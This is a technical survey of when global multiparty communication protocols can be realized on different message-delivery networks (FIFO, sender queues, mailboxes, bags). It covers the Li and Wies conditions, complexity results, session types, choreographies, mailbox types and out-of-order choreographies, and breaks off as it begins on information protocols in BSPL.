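States can differ in their data as well as in their position in the graph. In an example from Li and colleagues, two bidders negotiate how to split the price of a book, and the seller tells only the first bidder the price. If the bids so far are the same, the second bidder cannot distinguish a state in which the book costs 20 from one in which it costs 30.

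### The four conditions

Send Coherence requires that if an agent may send a message at one of two states it cannot tell apart, it must also be able to send that message at the other, either immediately or after exchanges that do not involve the agent. In the example with the bidders, the first bidder tells the seller when the two bids cover the price. If the second bidder had to do this instead, the protocol would fail the condition, because the same bids may cover a price of 20 but not one of 30.

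The condition can also fail without any data. *Global Protocols under Rendezvous Synchrony* (Li and Stutz, 2026) gives an example in which agent $p$ sends $q$ either $m_1$ or $m_2$, and agent $r$ must then send $q$ the same message. Nobody tells $r$ which message $p$ chose, so $r$ may send the wrong one.

No Mixed Choice forbids an agent from having a message to send in one state and a message to receive in another state that it cannot distinguish from the first. Suppose a manager either cancels a worker's report or tells a client to expect it, in which case the worker sends the report to the client. Send Coherence holds because every state that the worker cannot distinguish from the one where it sends the report can still lead to that one. But the worker does not know whether to send the report or wait for a cancellation. If it sends the report, it may violate the protocol, and if it waits,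 it may wait forever.

These two conditions are the same for every network. If a protocol violates either one, the agents can fail even if each message arrives as soon as it is sent. They follow the protocol until they reach the state where the uninformed agent should not send, and that agent then sends a message. Every network that Li and Wies consider permits such a run.

Generalized Receive Coherence does depend on the network. Suppose that $q$ cannot distinguish $s_1$ from $s_1'$, and that the protocol contains the exchanges

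$$s_1 \xrightarrow{\,p \to q : m\,} s_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_1' \xrightarrow{\,r \to q : m'\,} s_2',$$

where the senders or the messages differ. Start from $s_1'$, where $q$ should take $m'$ from $r$. Let the other agents continue in any way that the protocol and the network allow, with $r$ sending $m'$ as its first step and $q$ doing nothing. The condition fails if $q$ could then take $m$ from $p$.

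An agent must never be able to choose between two receptions. Li and Wies can require this because, in their definition of a protocol, each run lists an agent's receptions in a fixed order, and two runs can first diverge only where some sender makes a choice. If both receptions were correct, the receiver's choice between them would have to determine that sender's choice, which the sender may already have made or may be making independently.

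Prefix Extensibility also depends on the network. If the network permits a partial execution in which each agent has so far followed its part of a given protocol run, it must also permit a continuation in which every agent completes its part of that run. The two-sender protocol violates this condition on a mailbox. If $p_2$ sends first, both suppliers have followed their parts, but $q$ can never take the messages in the required order.

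Pairwise FIFO, sender queues and bags satisfy Prefix Extensibility for every protocol, because the agents can always complete the remaining exchanges of a run in order. The sender in the earliest incomplete exchange has completed all its earlier exchanges, so it can send the message if it has not already done so. The receiver is ready for the message for the same reason. In a pairwise or sender queue, any message ahead of this one would have to come from the same sender and belong to an earlier exchange. Those exchanges are all complete, so the message is at the head of its queue. In a bag, the receiver can take the message regardless of its position.

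The argument fails for a mailbox or a single shared queue, because the message at the front may come from another sender and belong to a later exchange. Of the five networks, only these two require checking the fourth condition.

If all four conditions hold, a designer can construct each agent's program by tracking the states that the agent cannot distinguish. Each program is a projection that merges the branches that look the same to its agent. Li and Wies show that, on every network they cover, these programs realize the protocol if any programs do. The network therefore affects whether a protocol is realizable, but not how to construct the programs. For these protocols, a test also gives the same result whether it considers every possible set of programs or only this one.

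### A protocol that needs sender queues

Li and Wies use the protocol $S_b$ to show that the receive condition can fail with pairwise FIFO but hold with sender queues. In $S_b$, $p$ selects a branch. With pairwise FIFO, $q$ may have the same message available from two senders at once. With sender queues, an earlier message from $r$ to $s$ delays the message from $r$ to $q$, so only one message is available to $q$. The following protocol works the same way.

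| First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|
| $p$ sends $m$ to $q$ | $p$ sends $m$ to $s$ |
| $q$ sends $m$ to $s$ | $r$ sends $m$ to $s$ |
| $r$ sends $m$ to $s$ | $r$ sends $m$ to $q$ |
| $r$ sends $m$ to $q$ | |

Before $q$ has received anything, the protocol may be at the start of the first branch, where $q$ should receive $m$ from $p$, or at the end of the second branch, where $q$ should receive $m$ from $r$. Agent $q$ cannot tell these two states apart.

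With pairwise FIFO, $r$ can send both of its messages immediately because it never has to wait. In the first branch, $m$ from $r$ may therefore reach $q$ before $m$ from $p$ does. In that case $q$ should not take the message from $r$, but in the second branch it must, because it will get no other. The receive condition fails, so the protocol is unrealizable.

With sender queues, $r$'s message to $q$ is queued behind its message to $s$. In the first branch, $s$ takes the message from $r$ only after receiving one from $q$, and $q$ sends that message only after taking $m$ from $p$. The message from $r$ therefore becomes available to $q$ only after $q$ has taken $m$, as the protocol requires. In the second branch, $p$ sends nothing to $q$, so $q$ has no other message to take instead of the one from $r$. The other conditions also hold, so the protocol is realizable. Sender queues allow a slow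 receiver to delay messages to an unrelated one, which is usually a disadvantage, but here the delay prevents $q$ from confusing the two branches.

### How to search for a competing message

Li and Wies check the receive condition by searching along the paths of the global protocol, which avoids examining every order in which the other agents could act. The search starts just after the exchange that $q$ should complete next and looks for a competing message that could become available while $q$ does nothing.

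The search keeps a list of blocked agents, which at first contains $q$. (With mailboxes, sender queues or a single queue, it also contains the sender of the message that $q$ should take.) At each exchange, the search applies one of these rules:

- If the sender is blocked, the exchange cannot take place, so its receiver is now waiting and joins the list.
- If the sender is free and the exchange is the one that carries the competing message, the search succeeds and the condition fails.
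- If the sender is free and the exchange is a different one, the search continues, unless the message would stay in front of the competing one. That happens if both use the same queue and the receiver is blocked.

The table shows the search on the first branch of the example. The search starts after $p$ has sent $m$ to $q$ and looks for the message from $r$ to $q$.

| Next exchange | Pairwise FIFO | Sender queue |
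|---|---|---|
| $q$ sends to $s$ | $q$ is blocked, so $s$ joins the list | $q$ is blocked, so $s$ joins the list |
| $r$ sends to $s$ | different queue, so the search continues | same queue and $s$ is blocked, so the search stops |
| $r$ sends to $q$ | $r$ is free, so the condition fails | not reached |

A similar search checks Prefix Extensibility for mailboxes and the single queue. For each exchange in which $p$ sends to $q$, it looks for a later message to $q$ that another agent can send independently of $p$ and $q$. The network could put such a message in front of the one from $p$, so the protocol fails if the search finds one.

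Loops and unrestricted data can make the number of paths infinite. Li and Wies therefore write the searches as recursive formulas in the logic μCLP and pass them to an existing solver, MuVal.

### Which networks the test covers

The test applies to any network whose channels satisfy eight axioms about inserting and removing messages.

| Axiom | Content |
|---|---|
| B1 | A sender can always insert a message. |
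| B2 | After a sender inserts a message into an empty channel, the receiver can remove it. |
| B3 | Nobody can remove a message from an empty channel. |
| B4 | If a receiver can remove a message, it still can after someone inserts another. |
| B5 | If some operations are possible after the insertion of a message that none of them removes, they are also possible without that insertion. |
| B6 | If a receiver can remove a message, inserting a second copy and then removing one has the same result as removing one and then inserting the copy. |
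| B7 | For two different messages, inserting one and then removing the other has the same result as doing so in the opposite order. |
| B8 | If a message was not removable before someone inserted it, inserting it and later removing it leaves the channel as if neither had happened. |

FIFO queues and bags satisfy all eight. A buffer of limited size violates B1 because it can be full. A channel that duplicates messages violates B8 because a copy may remain after the receiver removes the message. The test therefore does not cover a sender that retransmits after a broken connection, unless something removes the duplicates before they reach the channel.

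The axioms describe one channel at a time and do not restrict which agents share a channel. A network can use queues between some agents and bags between others, and the theorem still applies.

Rocq, a program that checks formal proofs, has verified the central theorem. The proof extends an earlier one for pairwise FIFO, about 15,000 lines long, from *Certified Implementability of Global Multiparty Protocols* (Li and Wies, 2025). The newer theorem assumes six general facts about how a network behaves. Proving these facts in Rocq for sender queues alone took about 5,000 lines, so Li and Wies looked for simpler axioms. They derived the six facts from the eight axioms in a conventional written proof.

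### How the classes of realizable protocols are related

Any message available to a receiver with sender queues is also available with pairwise FIFO, and any message available with pairwise FIFO is also available in a bag. Looser networks therefore offer more chances for two messages to compete. Li and Wies conclude that every protocol realizable on a bag is realizable with pairwise FIFO, and that every protocol realizable with pairwise FIFO is realizable with sender queues. Neither converse holds, because $S_a$, with its end marker, needs at least pairwise FIFO, and $S_b$ needs sender queues.

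They also prove that a protocol is realizable with mailboxes exactly when it is realizable with a single shared queue, even though the shared queue orders messages to different receivers as well.

Their conjecture that every mailbox-realizable protocol is also realizable with pairwise FIFO is false by their own conditions. In the three-agent example from Di Giusto and colleagues, $r$ can tell the branches apart only by the order of two messages. This protocol meets all four conditions with mailboxes but violates the receive condition with pairwise FIFO.

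The conditions do imply the weaker inclusion that every mailbox-realizable protocol is realizable with sender queues. On a mailbox, Prefix Extensibility requires that whenever a run contains two messages to the same receiver, sending the first influences sending the second. Until the receiver takes the first message, this influence can pass only through the first sender's later messages. A sender queue holds those back until the first message is taken, so the two messages are never available to the receiver at the same time.

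### Complexity and undecidability

Realizability is co-NP-complete for protocols that have a finite graph, possibly with loops, and in which one sender decides each choice. Li and colleagues proved this for pairwise FIFO, and Li and Wies extended it to the other four networks. Membership in co-NP means that every unrealizable protocol has a short proof of failure, here a path to a violation, that a computer can check quickly. A method that finds such a path quickly in every case is unlikely to exist.

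The hardness proof turns a logical formula into a protocol whose choices select truth values for the variables. A competing message becomes available to $q$ if and only if some assignment of truth values makes the formula true, so the protocol is realizable if and only if no assignment does. The result holds even if each choice is between messages from the same sender to the same receiver.

This does not conflict with the polynomial-time algorithm of Alur and colleagues, because that algorithm takes a list of complete charts as input, and a protocol can describe far more enactments than it has states. For example, ten two-way choices in a row give 1,024 enactments.

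Realizability is harder to decide when the protocol is described more compactly. Li and colleagues show that if a designer encodes the states of a finite protocol with variables and formulas, realizability with pairwise FIFO becomes PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. With unrestricted data, the problem is undecidable, so a tool for such protocols must sometimes fail to give an answer.

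Requiring that one sender make each choice also excludes some realizable protocols. Di Giusto and colleagues describe a simplified version of MQTT in which either of two clients may publish first. No single agent decides which client does, but the protocol is realizable because each client communicates with its own thread of the broker.

The method of Di Giusto and colleagues can handle such a protocol if it has a complement, a second global protocol that describes exactly the synchronous message sequence charts that the first excludes. Not every protocol has a complement, but they can always construct one if there are at most three agents or if one sender decides each choice. Realizability is then decidable in at most exponential memory for pairwise FIFO, unordered and causal delivery. The method relies on these models being causally closed, so it does not extend to mailboxes. It covers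 causal delivery, which is not among the five networks in Li and Wies's test.

### Synchronous communication as a special case

Di Giusto and colleagues first check whether the protocol is realizable with fully synchronous communication. They prove that a protocol that fails this check is unrealizable on every network that permits all synchronous runs, including all the asynchronous models discussed so far. When a complement is available, the synchronous check is in PSPACE, so it can rule out a protocol with comparatively little computation before delivery order is considered.

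A protocol that passes the check may still fail on an asynchronous network. One example is the protocol in which $r$ must repeat $p$'s choice without knowing what $p$ chose. It is realizable on a synchronous network, where an exchange takes place only when both agents are ready for it, so $r$ can offer both messages and $q$ accepts only the one that matches $p$'s choice. On an asynchronous network, $r$ could send the wrong message before $q$ could refuse it.

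Li and Stutz prove that synchronous realizability is undecidable in general, so removing the channels does not make the problem easy. They treat two exchanges as independent if no agent takes part in both, and find two large classes of protocols for which an algorithm exists:

- In an unambiguous protocol, the graph represents each enactment by only one ordering of its independent exchanges. Realizability is then decidable in exponential time. This class includes the protocols in which one sender decides each choice.
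- In the other class, independence is transitive: if exchange $a$ is independent of $b$, and $b$ of $c$, then $a$ is independent of $c$. The time limit is then doubly exponential in the size of the protocol.

Whether a protocol is realizable can also depend on the exact form of synchrony. *Decision Problems for Global Protocol Specifications* (Li, 2025) gives a protocol that is realizable when sender and receiver must both be ready, but not in the looser RSC model.

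### The test in practice

Li and Wies implemented their test in Sprout(A), which extends an earlier tool for pairwise FIFO. The user supplies a global protocol and selects one of the five networks. The tool first checks that the protocol meets the basic restrictions, such as having one sender for each choice, and then tests the four conditions.

They ran it on 42 protocols, including idealized web services, distributed protocols and five small examples of their own. The tests ran on a 2024 MacBook Air with an M3 chip and 16 GB of memory, with a limit of 15 seconds for each formula sent to the solver. The table shows how many protocols received each verdict and the average times, which cover only the protocols that finished on all five networks.

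| Network | Realizable | Not realizable | No answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender queue | 31 | 10 | 1 | 5.8 s |
| Pairwise FIFO | 28 | 12 | 2 | 6.7 s |
| Mailbox | 18 | 24 | 0 | 7.6 s |
| One shared queue | 18 | 24 | 0 | 7.1 s |
| Bag | 15 | 26 | 1 | 12.6 s |

The bag takes longest to test because, according to Li and Wies, messages can become available in more orders. A designer can still test a protocol of this size on all five networks in about a minute.

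The 13 protocols that pass with pairwise FIFO but fail on a bag include a calculator service and the OAuth authorization protocol. DoubleBuffering and PlusMinus, like TwoBuyer, pass on both networks but fail with mailboxes.

The relations between the classes can settle a case that the tool cannot. For one version of a number-guessing game, the tool ran out of time checking pairwise FIFO but found the protocol realizable on a bag. Every protocol realizable on a bag is also realizable with pairwise FIFO, so this one is too.

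The published results for a protocol called TravelAgency are inconsistent. It is listed with two participants, and it passes with pairwise FIFO but fails with mailboxes. With only two agents, each mailbox has a single sender, so the two networks are the same and the verdicts should agree. Either the number of participants or one of the verdicts must be wrong, so the number of protocols that pass with mailboxes could be off by one.

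The counts do not show how often protocols in general depend on delivery order. Most of the benchmarks come from research on session types, which usually assumes pairwise FIFO, so their designers had little reason to make the protocols work without it.

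## How session types and choreographies deal with delivery order

A session type is a formal description of a conversation. Checking a program against one is simplest if messages arrive in the order the type lists them, and most of the theory assumes they do. Li and Wies describe pairwise FIFO as the predominant network model both for session types and for choreographic programming, in which a programmer writes one program for all the participants. Both traditions have mostly used simple rules instead of a full realizability test. These rules are easy to check but reject some protocols that agents could carry out.

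### From a global type to a checked program

The first session types covered two parties. A buyer's type might specify that the buyer sends a title, receives a price, and then chooses *ok* or *quit*. After *ok*, the buyer sends an address and receives a delivery date. The seller's type mirrors this by swapping sends and receives and replacing each choice with a wait for the other side's choice. If the two types mirror each other, the two programs are compatible.

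With three parties, no participant's type contains the whole conversation, so there is nothing to mirror. In *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types* (2008), Honda, Yoshida and Carbone therefore start from a global type, which is a global protocol that also states the type of each value and the channel that carries it. In their main example, two buyers pool their money for a book:

1. Buyer1 sends Seller a title on channel $s$.
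2. Seller sends Buyer1 the price on $b_1$.
3. Seller sends Buyer2 the price on $b_2$.
4. Buyer1 sends Buyer2 the amount it will contribute on $b_2'$.
5. Buyer2 sends Seller *ok* or *quit* on $s$. After *ok*, Buyer2 sends an address on $s$ and Seller returns a delivery date on $b_2$.

Projection keeps only the steps that involve one participant. The result for Buyer2 is

$$b_2?\langle int\rangle;\ b_2'?\langle int\rangle;\ s\oplus\{ok: s!\langle string\rangle;\ b_2?\langle date\rangle;\ end,\quad quit: end\},$$

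where $?$ marks a reception, $!$ a send, and $\oplus$ a choice that Buyer2 makes itself. A compiler checks Buyer2's program against this type without looking at the other two programs. If all three programs pass, no program receives a value of the wrong type, and the exchanges follow the global type. Under a further condition on the programs, the conversation also never gets stuck.

By 2025, according to Li and colleagues, programmers could use multiparty session types in at least 16 languages, including Python, Java, Go and Rust.

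### Identifying a message by its position

Honda and colleagues build delivery order into the rules for running programs. They give every channel a FIFO queue that never loses a value, and compare this queue to a pipe in a transport like TCP.

A short example shows what this assumption buys. One program sends the number 3 and then the value *true* on channel $s$, and another receives two values on $s$. Their types are

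$$s!\langle nat\rangle;\ s!\langle bool\rangle;\ end \qquad\text{and}\qquad s?\langle nat\rangle;\ s?\langle bool\rangle;\ end.$$

The queue holds 3 and *true* without labels, so the receiver identifies the number only by its position at the front. On an unordered network, the receiver could take *true* first and try to do arithmetic with it, even though both programs passed the type check. If both values were numbers, the mix-up would not cause a type error.

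The proof that typed programs are safe also depends on the order. After the first send, the sender's remaining type covers only the boolean, and the number is in the queue. Honda and colleagues treat the queued number as an output that has moved out of the program. Reading the queue and then the remaining program still gives a number followed by a boolean, as the receiver expects. A bag has no first element, so the type could not be put back together this way.

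Most session type systems also assume that communication never fails, as Hou, Lagaillardie and Yoshida (2024) point out in *Fearless Asynchronous Communications with Timed Multiparty Session Protocols*. Some later systems, based on affine session types, account for failures. Queues remain the standard model of asynchrony. *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (2026) uses one to define how programs run, but also gives those programs a mathematical meaning that needs no queue.

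### Sharing a channel

In Honda and colleagues' theory, FIFO order applies to each channel rather than to each pair of agents. Buyer2 receives two integers, the price and Buyer1's contribution, from different senders, and either may arrive first. On a single channel, Buyer2 could mistake one for the other, so the designer gives each sender its own channel. The same problem occurs when two suppliers share a buyer's mailbox.

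Under a rule called linearity, two exchanges may share a channel if they are in different branches of a choice. Otherwise, one chain of dependencies must order their sends, and another must order their receptions. Three relations between an earlier and a later exchange can form such chains.

| Relation between the exchanges | Order it guarantees |
|---|---|
| They have the same receiver | The receiver takes the earlier message first |
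| The receiver of the earlier message sends the later one | The later send follows the earlier reception |
| They have the same sender and channel | The sender sends in order, and the queue keeps that order |

The chain for sends may use only the last two relations. The chain for receptions uses the first two and must end with the first. The third relation relies on FIFO delivery. Unrolling each loop once is enough to check a protocol with loops.

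In the two-buyer protocol, Buyer1's title and Buyer2's answer share channel $s$ although they have different senders. The rule allows this because Seller receives the title before it sends Buyer2 the price, and Buyer2 waits for the price before it answers.

Linearity is stricter than necessary when the receiver has a mailbox. Suppose that in Indirect Payment, the buyer's Accept and the bank's Transfer share a channel to the seller. If messages enter the seller's mailbox the moment they are sent, Accept always comes before Transfer. Linearity still rejects the protocol, because Accept and Instruct use different channels and none of the three relations connects them.

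The rejection makes sense within the theory because Honda and colleagues treat two types as equal if they differ only in the order of consecutive sends on different channels. A buyer's program that sends Instruct before Accept therefore also passes the type check, and Transfer may then enter the queue first. The designer can satisfy the rule by giving Transfer its own channel.

This equality between types also means that a global type may guarantee little about message order. If Alice's protocol lists Cancel to Bob and then Reserve to Carol, on different channels, her program may send Reserve first and still have the right type.

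### Rules for choices

When one participant chooses a branch, the others must either learn of the choice or be able to behave the same way in every branch. Honda and colleagues' projection enforces this by requiring any participant who neither makes nor receives the choice to have the same type in every branch. In one example, A sends B either *ok* or *quit*, and C then sends D a boolean after *ok* but a number after *quit*. Nobody tells C what A chose, so projection is undefined and the check rejects the protocol.

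The requirement also rejects some workable protocols. Suppose A sends B *ok* or *quit*, and B forwards the same label to C. The projections for C are "receive *ok*" in one branch and "receive *quit*" in the other, so the protocol fails the requirement, although C could wait for either label. Agents could carry out this protocol even on an unordered network, because only one message is in transit at a time.

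Castagna, Dezani-Ciancaglini and Padovani (2012), in *On Global Types and Multi-Party Sessions*, accept the forwarding protocol. Their projection also requires one participant to make each choice, but the others need only a single behavior that suits every branch, and "receive *ok* or *quit*" qualifies. They sort the global types that nobody can implement into three groups, from the mildest flaw to the most severe:

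- **No sequentiality.** The protocol requires *p* to send *a* to *q* before *r* sends *b* to *s*, but *r* cannot know whether *q* has received *a*. The designer can repair the protocol by dropping the required order.
- **No knowledge for choice.** An agent must behave differently depending on a choice it has not learned of. If it must repeat another agent's choice, for example, the protocol violates Send Coherence in Li and Wies's test.
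- **No knowledge, no choice.** The protocol contains a nonlocal choice, and Castagna and colleagues see no obvious repair that keeps the intended meaning.

The channels in this theory are pairwise FIFO. An exchange counts as having happened when the receiver takes the message, so a sequence in the global type constrains the order of receptions, like the RR reading of "before". Alice's change of reservation therefore has the first flaw.

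Castagna and colleagues' definition of a correct implementation is looser than the equality that Li and Wies require. If $tr(\Delta)$ is the set of sequences that the agents produce and $tr(G)$ is the set that the global type permits, then the agents are correct when

$$tr(\Delta) \subseteq tr(G) \subseteq tr(\Delta)^{\circ},$$

where the circle adds every reordering of the sequences in the set. The agents may never leave the protocol, but they do not have to produce every permitted order. If a seller may send a price and a description in either order, a projection that always sends the description first is correct. An equality test would reject this projection because it never produces the other order.

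The definition by Castagna and colleagues requires that all the agents be able to finish from every situation they can reach. This excludes two agents that exchange messages forever, even though they never get stuck and many session type systems accept them.

### Connected choreographies

Research on web services led to another set of rules. Lanese and colleagues introduced them in their 2008 comparison of global and local descriptions, and Lanese, Montesi and Zavattaro (2013), in *Amending Choreographies*, restate three conditions in a form that a program can check and repair:

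- **Connectedness for sequence.** If one part of a choreography follows another, whoever receives the last message of the first part must send the first message of the second. With parallel threads or choices, this applies to every possible last and first message.
- **Unique points of choice.** The same role must send the first message in every branch, and every branch must involve the same roles.
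- **Causality safety.** If two exchanges use the same operation name, the send of each and the reception of the other must be in a fixed causal order, or belong to branches that exclude each other.

These conditions are sufficient under all the interpretations in the 2008 comparison, from synchronous to asynchronous. The first condition is much of the reason. In a connected choreography with no parallel threads, as in Purchase, at most one message is in transit at a time, so the network cannot reorder messages.

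Both conditions are restrictive. The first forbids one role from sending twice in a row, so it rejects Want+WillPay even on a FIFO network. It also rejects the two-buyer protocol as Honda and colleagues list it, because Seller sends the price to Buyer1 and then to Buyer2. A designer can use Lanese and colleagues' procedure to add hidden messages until such a choreography is connected. The second condition rejects even the harmless protocol in which *a* may write to *b* or to *c*.

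Causality safety is necessary because an operation name, not a position, identifies each message. In this model, a send does not name its target, and a reception does not name the expected sender. If *a* sends *o* to *b* while *c* sends *o* to *d* in a parallel thread, *d* may take the message meant for *b*. Naming the sender and receiver would solve this case, but not one where two parallel threads each contain a message *o* from *b* to *c*.

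### Realizable protocols that the rules miss

The usual projections are sound, meaning that any protocol they accept can be implemented, but incomplete. Li and colleagues write that they often fail on protocols that can be implemented. In one of their examples, the branch can be identified only from the data.

In this protocol, *p* receives a number $x$ and sends $x+2$ to *r*. It then sends *q* one message if $x$ is even and a different one if $x$ is odd. Next, *p* and *q* each send *r* a value, and *r* must subtract the second value from the first. In the even branch *p*'s value comes first, and in the odd branch *q*'s does. *r* receives no message naming the branch, but $x+2$ has the same parity as $x$, so *r* can work out which value to take first.

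A rule that compares only the pattern of exchanges rejects this protocol, because *r* has to receive first from a different sender in each branch and has received no label. If *p* could send *r* any number greater than $x$, the rejection would be correct, since *r* could no longer tell the branch from the number's parity. A checker has to reason about the numbers to tell these two versions apart.

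Some recent work replaces the rules with an exact test and leaves type checking as a separate step. Li and Stutz note that an exact test for realizability on an asynchronous network can also yield an exact test of whether a given set of local programs implements a protocol. Their type system for synchronous communication checks programs against finite automata and lets a program choose between sending and receiving.

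### Programs that send earlier than their type

Programmers often want to send a message earlier than its type specifies, to avoid wasting time. Asynchronous subtyping determines when this is safe. In Purchase, the buyer's projection after Accept specifies receiving Deliver and then sending Payment. Under asynchronous subtyping, a buyer's program may send Payment immediately after Accept and then wait for Deliver. The seller receives Accept, sends Deliver and then receives Payment, which is already waiting.

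The seller's type is to send Deliver and then receive Payment, and its program cannot make the opposite change by waiting for Payment first. A buyer that waited for Deliver would then never send Payment, and both would be stuck. Similar reasoning determines which neighboring actions a program may swap under pairwise FIFO, provided the actions do not depend on each other's data or on a choice the program has not yet learned.

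| Order in the type | May the program swap them? |
|---|---|
| Receive, then send | Yes |
| Send, then receive | No, because another agent may be waiting for the send |
| Send to two different agents | Yes |
| Send twice to the same agent | No, because the receiver relies on their positions |
| Receive from two different agents | Yes |
| Receive twice from the same agent | No, because the queue fixes their order |

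Longer programs can combine many swaps across loops and choices, which makes it harder to decide whether a replacement is safe. *Precise Subtyping for Asynchronous Multiparty Sessions* defines a relation that accepts every safe replacement and no unsafe one, by splitting types with choices into pieces without choices and comparing the pieces. In *Asynchronous Global Protocols, Precisely*, Pischke and Yoshida study how this relation works with global protocols, so that separate teams can optimize their own programs before combining them.

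Under asynchronous subtyping, messages from one sender to one receiver keep their order, and the receiver still identifies them by position. Subtyping can create a dependence on FIFO delivery that the original protocol did not have. Purchase works on any network, but if the buyer sends Payment early, two of the buyer's messages may be in transit together, and a seller that identifies messages by position could confuse them on an unordered network.

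An early send also changes what the agents do, even when it is safe. Li and Wies's definition of fidelity preserves each agent's own sequence of events, so a run in which the buyer pays before it receives the goods is outside the protocol. Subtyping allows the early payment because the programs still communicate without errors and can continue. If the order of Deliver and Payment protects the buyer from paying for goods that never arrive, the buyer's programmer should not send Payment early.

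### Mailbox types

*Mailbox Types for Unordered Interactions* (de'Liguoro and Padovani, 2018) presents a type system for programs that receive selectively from a mailbox, such as those written in Erlang or with Scala's actor libraries. The type system treats the mailbox as unordered and identifies messages by their tags instead of their positions.

A mailbox type states what a program may put into a mailbox, marked $!$, or must be ready to take out, marked $?$. The contents form a pattern. $A\cdot B$ means one message of each kind, $A+B$ means one or the other, and $A^{*}$ means any number of $A$ messages. For Want+WillPay, the types are

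$$!(Want\cdot WillPay) \text{ for the buyer} \qquad\text{and}\qquad ?(Want\cdot WillPay) \text{ for the seller.}$$

$A\cdot B$ and $B\cdot A$ are the same pattern, so the seller may receive the messages in either order. The type also accepts a buyer that sends WillPay first, so a designer who needs Want to be sent first has to enforce that order another way.

Mailbox types can still express that a program must handle some messages later. In de'Liguoro and Padovani's example, several users compete for a lock. A free lock waits for *acquire* messages, and a busy lock waits for *release* and leaves any new *acquire* messages in the mailbox. Without the arguments of the messages, the lock's types are

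$$?\,acquire^{*} \text{ when free} \qquad\text{and}\qquad ?(release\cdot acquire^{*}) \text{ when busy.}$$

When the lock accepts a request, its reply includes a reference of type $!release$ to its mailbox. Only a user with this reference can release the lock, and that user must eventually do so. The lock's mailbox therefore never contains a *release* while the lock is free, whatever order the messages arrive in.

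The type checker combines what different programs do with the same mailbox. If one program stores $A$ and another stores $B$, together they store $A\cdot B$. If a reader expects $A\cdot B$ and a writer supplies $A$, then $B$ must still come from elsewhere. Only one program may read from a mailbox at a time. Otherwise, one reader might expect $A$ to carry a boolean and another might expect it to carry an integer, and each could take the other's message.

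A receiver can also learn less from a message when delivery is unordered. Suppose a mailbox will contain either $A$ and $C$, or $B$ and $A$, written as the pattern $A\cdot C + B\cdot A$. In a FIFO protocol that lists the messages in this order, the receiver can tell from the first message which case it is in. In an unordered mailbox, a receiver that takes $A$ could be in either case, so the type checker requires the rest of the program to handle both $B$ and $C$.

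Tags alone do not prevent deadlock. In another of de'Liguoro and Padovani's examples, a bank account that makes a transfer asks the other account to accept the money and then handles only the reply. If two accounts start transfers to each other at the same time, each waits for a reply while the other's request sits unread. The type system excludes such cases by recording which mailboxes depend on which others and rejecting cycles. Programs that pass the check never fail because of an unexpected message and never deadlock. For a smaller class of programs, de'Liguoro and Padovani also prove that every message can eventually be consumed.

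On Li and Wies's bag, no receiver can correctly handle a stream of *m* messages followed by an end marker. Here the stream has the pattern $m^{*}\cdot end$, and a receiver that finds the marker early can keep taking *m* messages until it can delete the mailbox. Deletion is possible only when the mailbox is empty and no other program can still write to it, so the receiver can use it to detect the end of the stream. On one machine, the system running the programs could track which of them can write to a mailbox. Agents on different machines would probably need to exchange more messages to establish that no other agent can still write to it.

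### Out-of-order choreographies

In choreographic programming, a compiler projects one program into a separate program for each participant. Participants normally follow the order of the source text. If *q* must process a value from $p_1$ and then one from $p_2$, but the value from $p_2$ arrives first, *q* sits idle even though it has work it could do.

*Ozone* (Plyukhin, Peressotti and Montesi, 2024) lets a participant execute instructions out of order, unless an instruction needs a value that an earlier one has yet to produce or the participant is still waiting to learn which branch of a choice to follow. The paper's formal model, $O_3$, also lets the network deliver messages in any order.

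When processes can execute instructions out of order, it is harder to match messages to instructions. In one example, a server receives a text from a content service and a key from a key service, and forwards both to a client. In the source program, the server forwards the text first, but a server that executes out of order forwards whichever arrives first. Both are character strings from the same sender, so the client may store the key as the text. Plyukhin and colleagues call this a communication integrity violation. Pairwise FIFO delivery cannot prevent it, because the server itself sent the key first.

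The server could first send the client a message identifying which string comes next. This requires an extra message and works only with FIFO, since the announcement and the strings might otherwise arrive out of order. Plyukhin and colleagues instead attach to each message the line number of the instruction that sent it, so the client can identify a string from line 3 as the text and a string from line 4 as the key.

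Line numbers are not enough to tell messages apart once a program calls the same procedure twice. Suppose *p* and *q* run a procedure with $r_1$ on line 7 and again with $r_2$ on line 8, and *q* answers *p* on line 5 of the procedure. Both answers carry the number 5, so each message also needs a token that identifies the call. One participant could choose the token and distribute it, but the others would have to wait for it.

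The participants can avoid this wait by computing the token themselves. If a call on line $l$ occurs inside a call with token $t$, the new token is

$$nextToken(l,t) = l :: t,$$

which is the list $t$ with $l$ added at the front. The main program has the empty list, so the first answer carries the key $(5,[7])$ and the second $(5,[8])$. Every participant in a call computes the same token, and different calls have different tokens. A participant accepts a message for an instruction only if the line number and the token both match.

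Plyukhin and colleagues prove that $O_3$ choreographies never deadlock and never bind a message to the wrong variable. They also prove that the separate programs produced by projection behave like the original choreography. None of these results needs FIFO delivery.

Keys also let a receiver find the end of a stream. In one of Plyukhin and colleagues' examples, a producer sends a value, then a message that says either *more* or *done*, and repeats the procedure after *more*. Each round has its own token. If *done* overtakes earlier messages, its key shows which round it belongs to, and the consumer waits until it has worked through the earlier rounds. The consumer may process the values in any order. With the list representation, however, each round adds a number to the token, so the thousandth round's token is about a thousand numbers long. The proofs only require that different calls get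 different tokens, so a more compact encoding could also work.

Running a protocol out of order can change its outcome as well as its speed. If two buyers ask a seller for its last item, the seller in a conventional choreography always sells it to the buyer listed first. In $O_3$, the buyer whose request arrives first gets it. Designers often want this behavior, and algorithms such as leader election depend on it, but it makes programs harder to reason about.

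Plyukhin and colleagues implemented the approach as Ozone, a library for the choreographic language Choral. They tested it on small benchmarks and on a system that serves predictions from machine learning models. Out-of-order execution greatly reduced delays, increased throughput, and brought performance close to that of hand-written programs in the actor framework Akka.

The method suits programs that a compiler generates from one source, since they all share its line numbers. Agents written separately by different organizations have no common source, so the protocol would have to specify the identifiers that each message carries.

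## Protocols that constrain information instead of order

Information protocols specify the identifiers that each message carries. They use message contents to determine when an agent may send a message, specifying what the sender must know instead of which message comes next. They do not restrict when an agent may receive a message. Christie justifies this approach in *Information-based Decentralized Systems* by arguing that agents may be unable to follow rules based on a single global sequence, because observers in different places may see the same events in different orders.

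Munindar Singh introduced BSPL (the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language), the main language for writing such protocols, in 2011. *Semantics and Verification of Information-Based Protocols* (Singh, 2012) formally defines the language's meaning and shows how to check protocols for errors.

### The rule for sending

A BSPL protocol lists roles, parameters and messages. A parameter is a named piece of information, such as a price, and binding it means giving it a value. The order in which the designer lists the messages has no effect.

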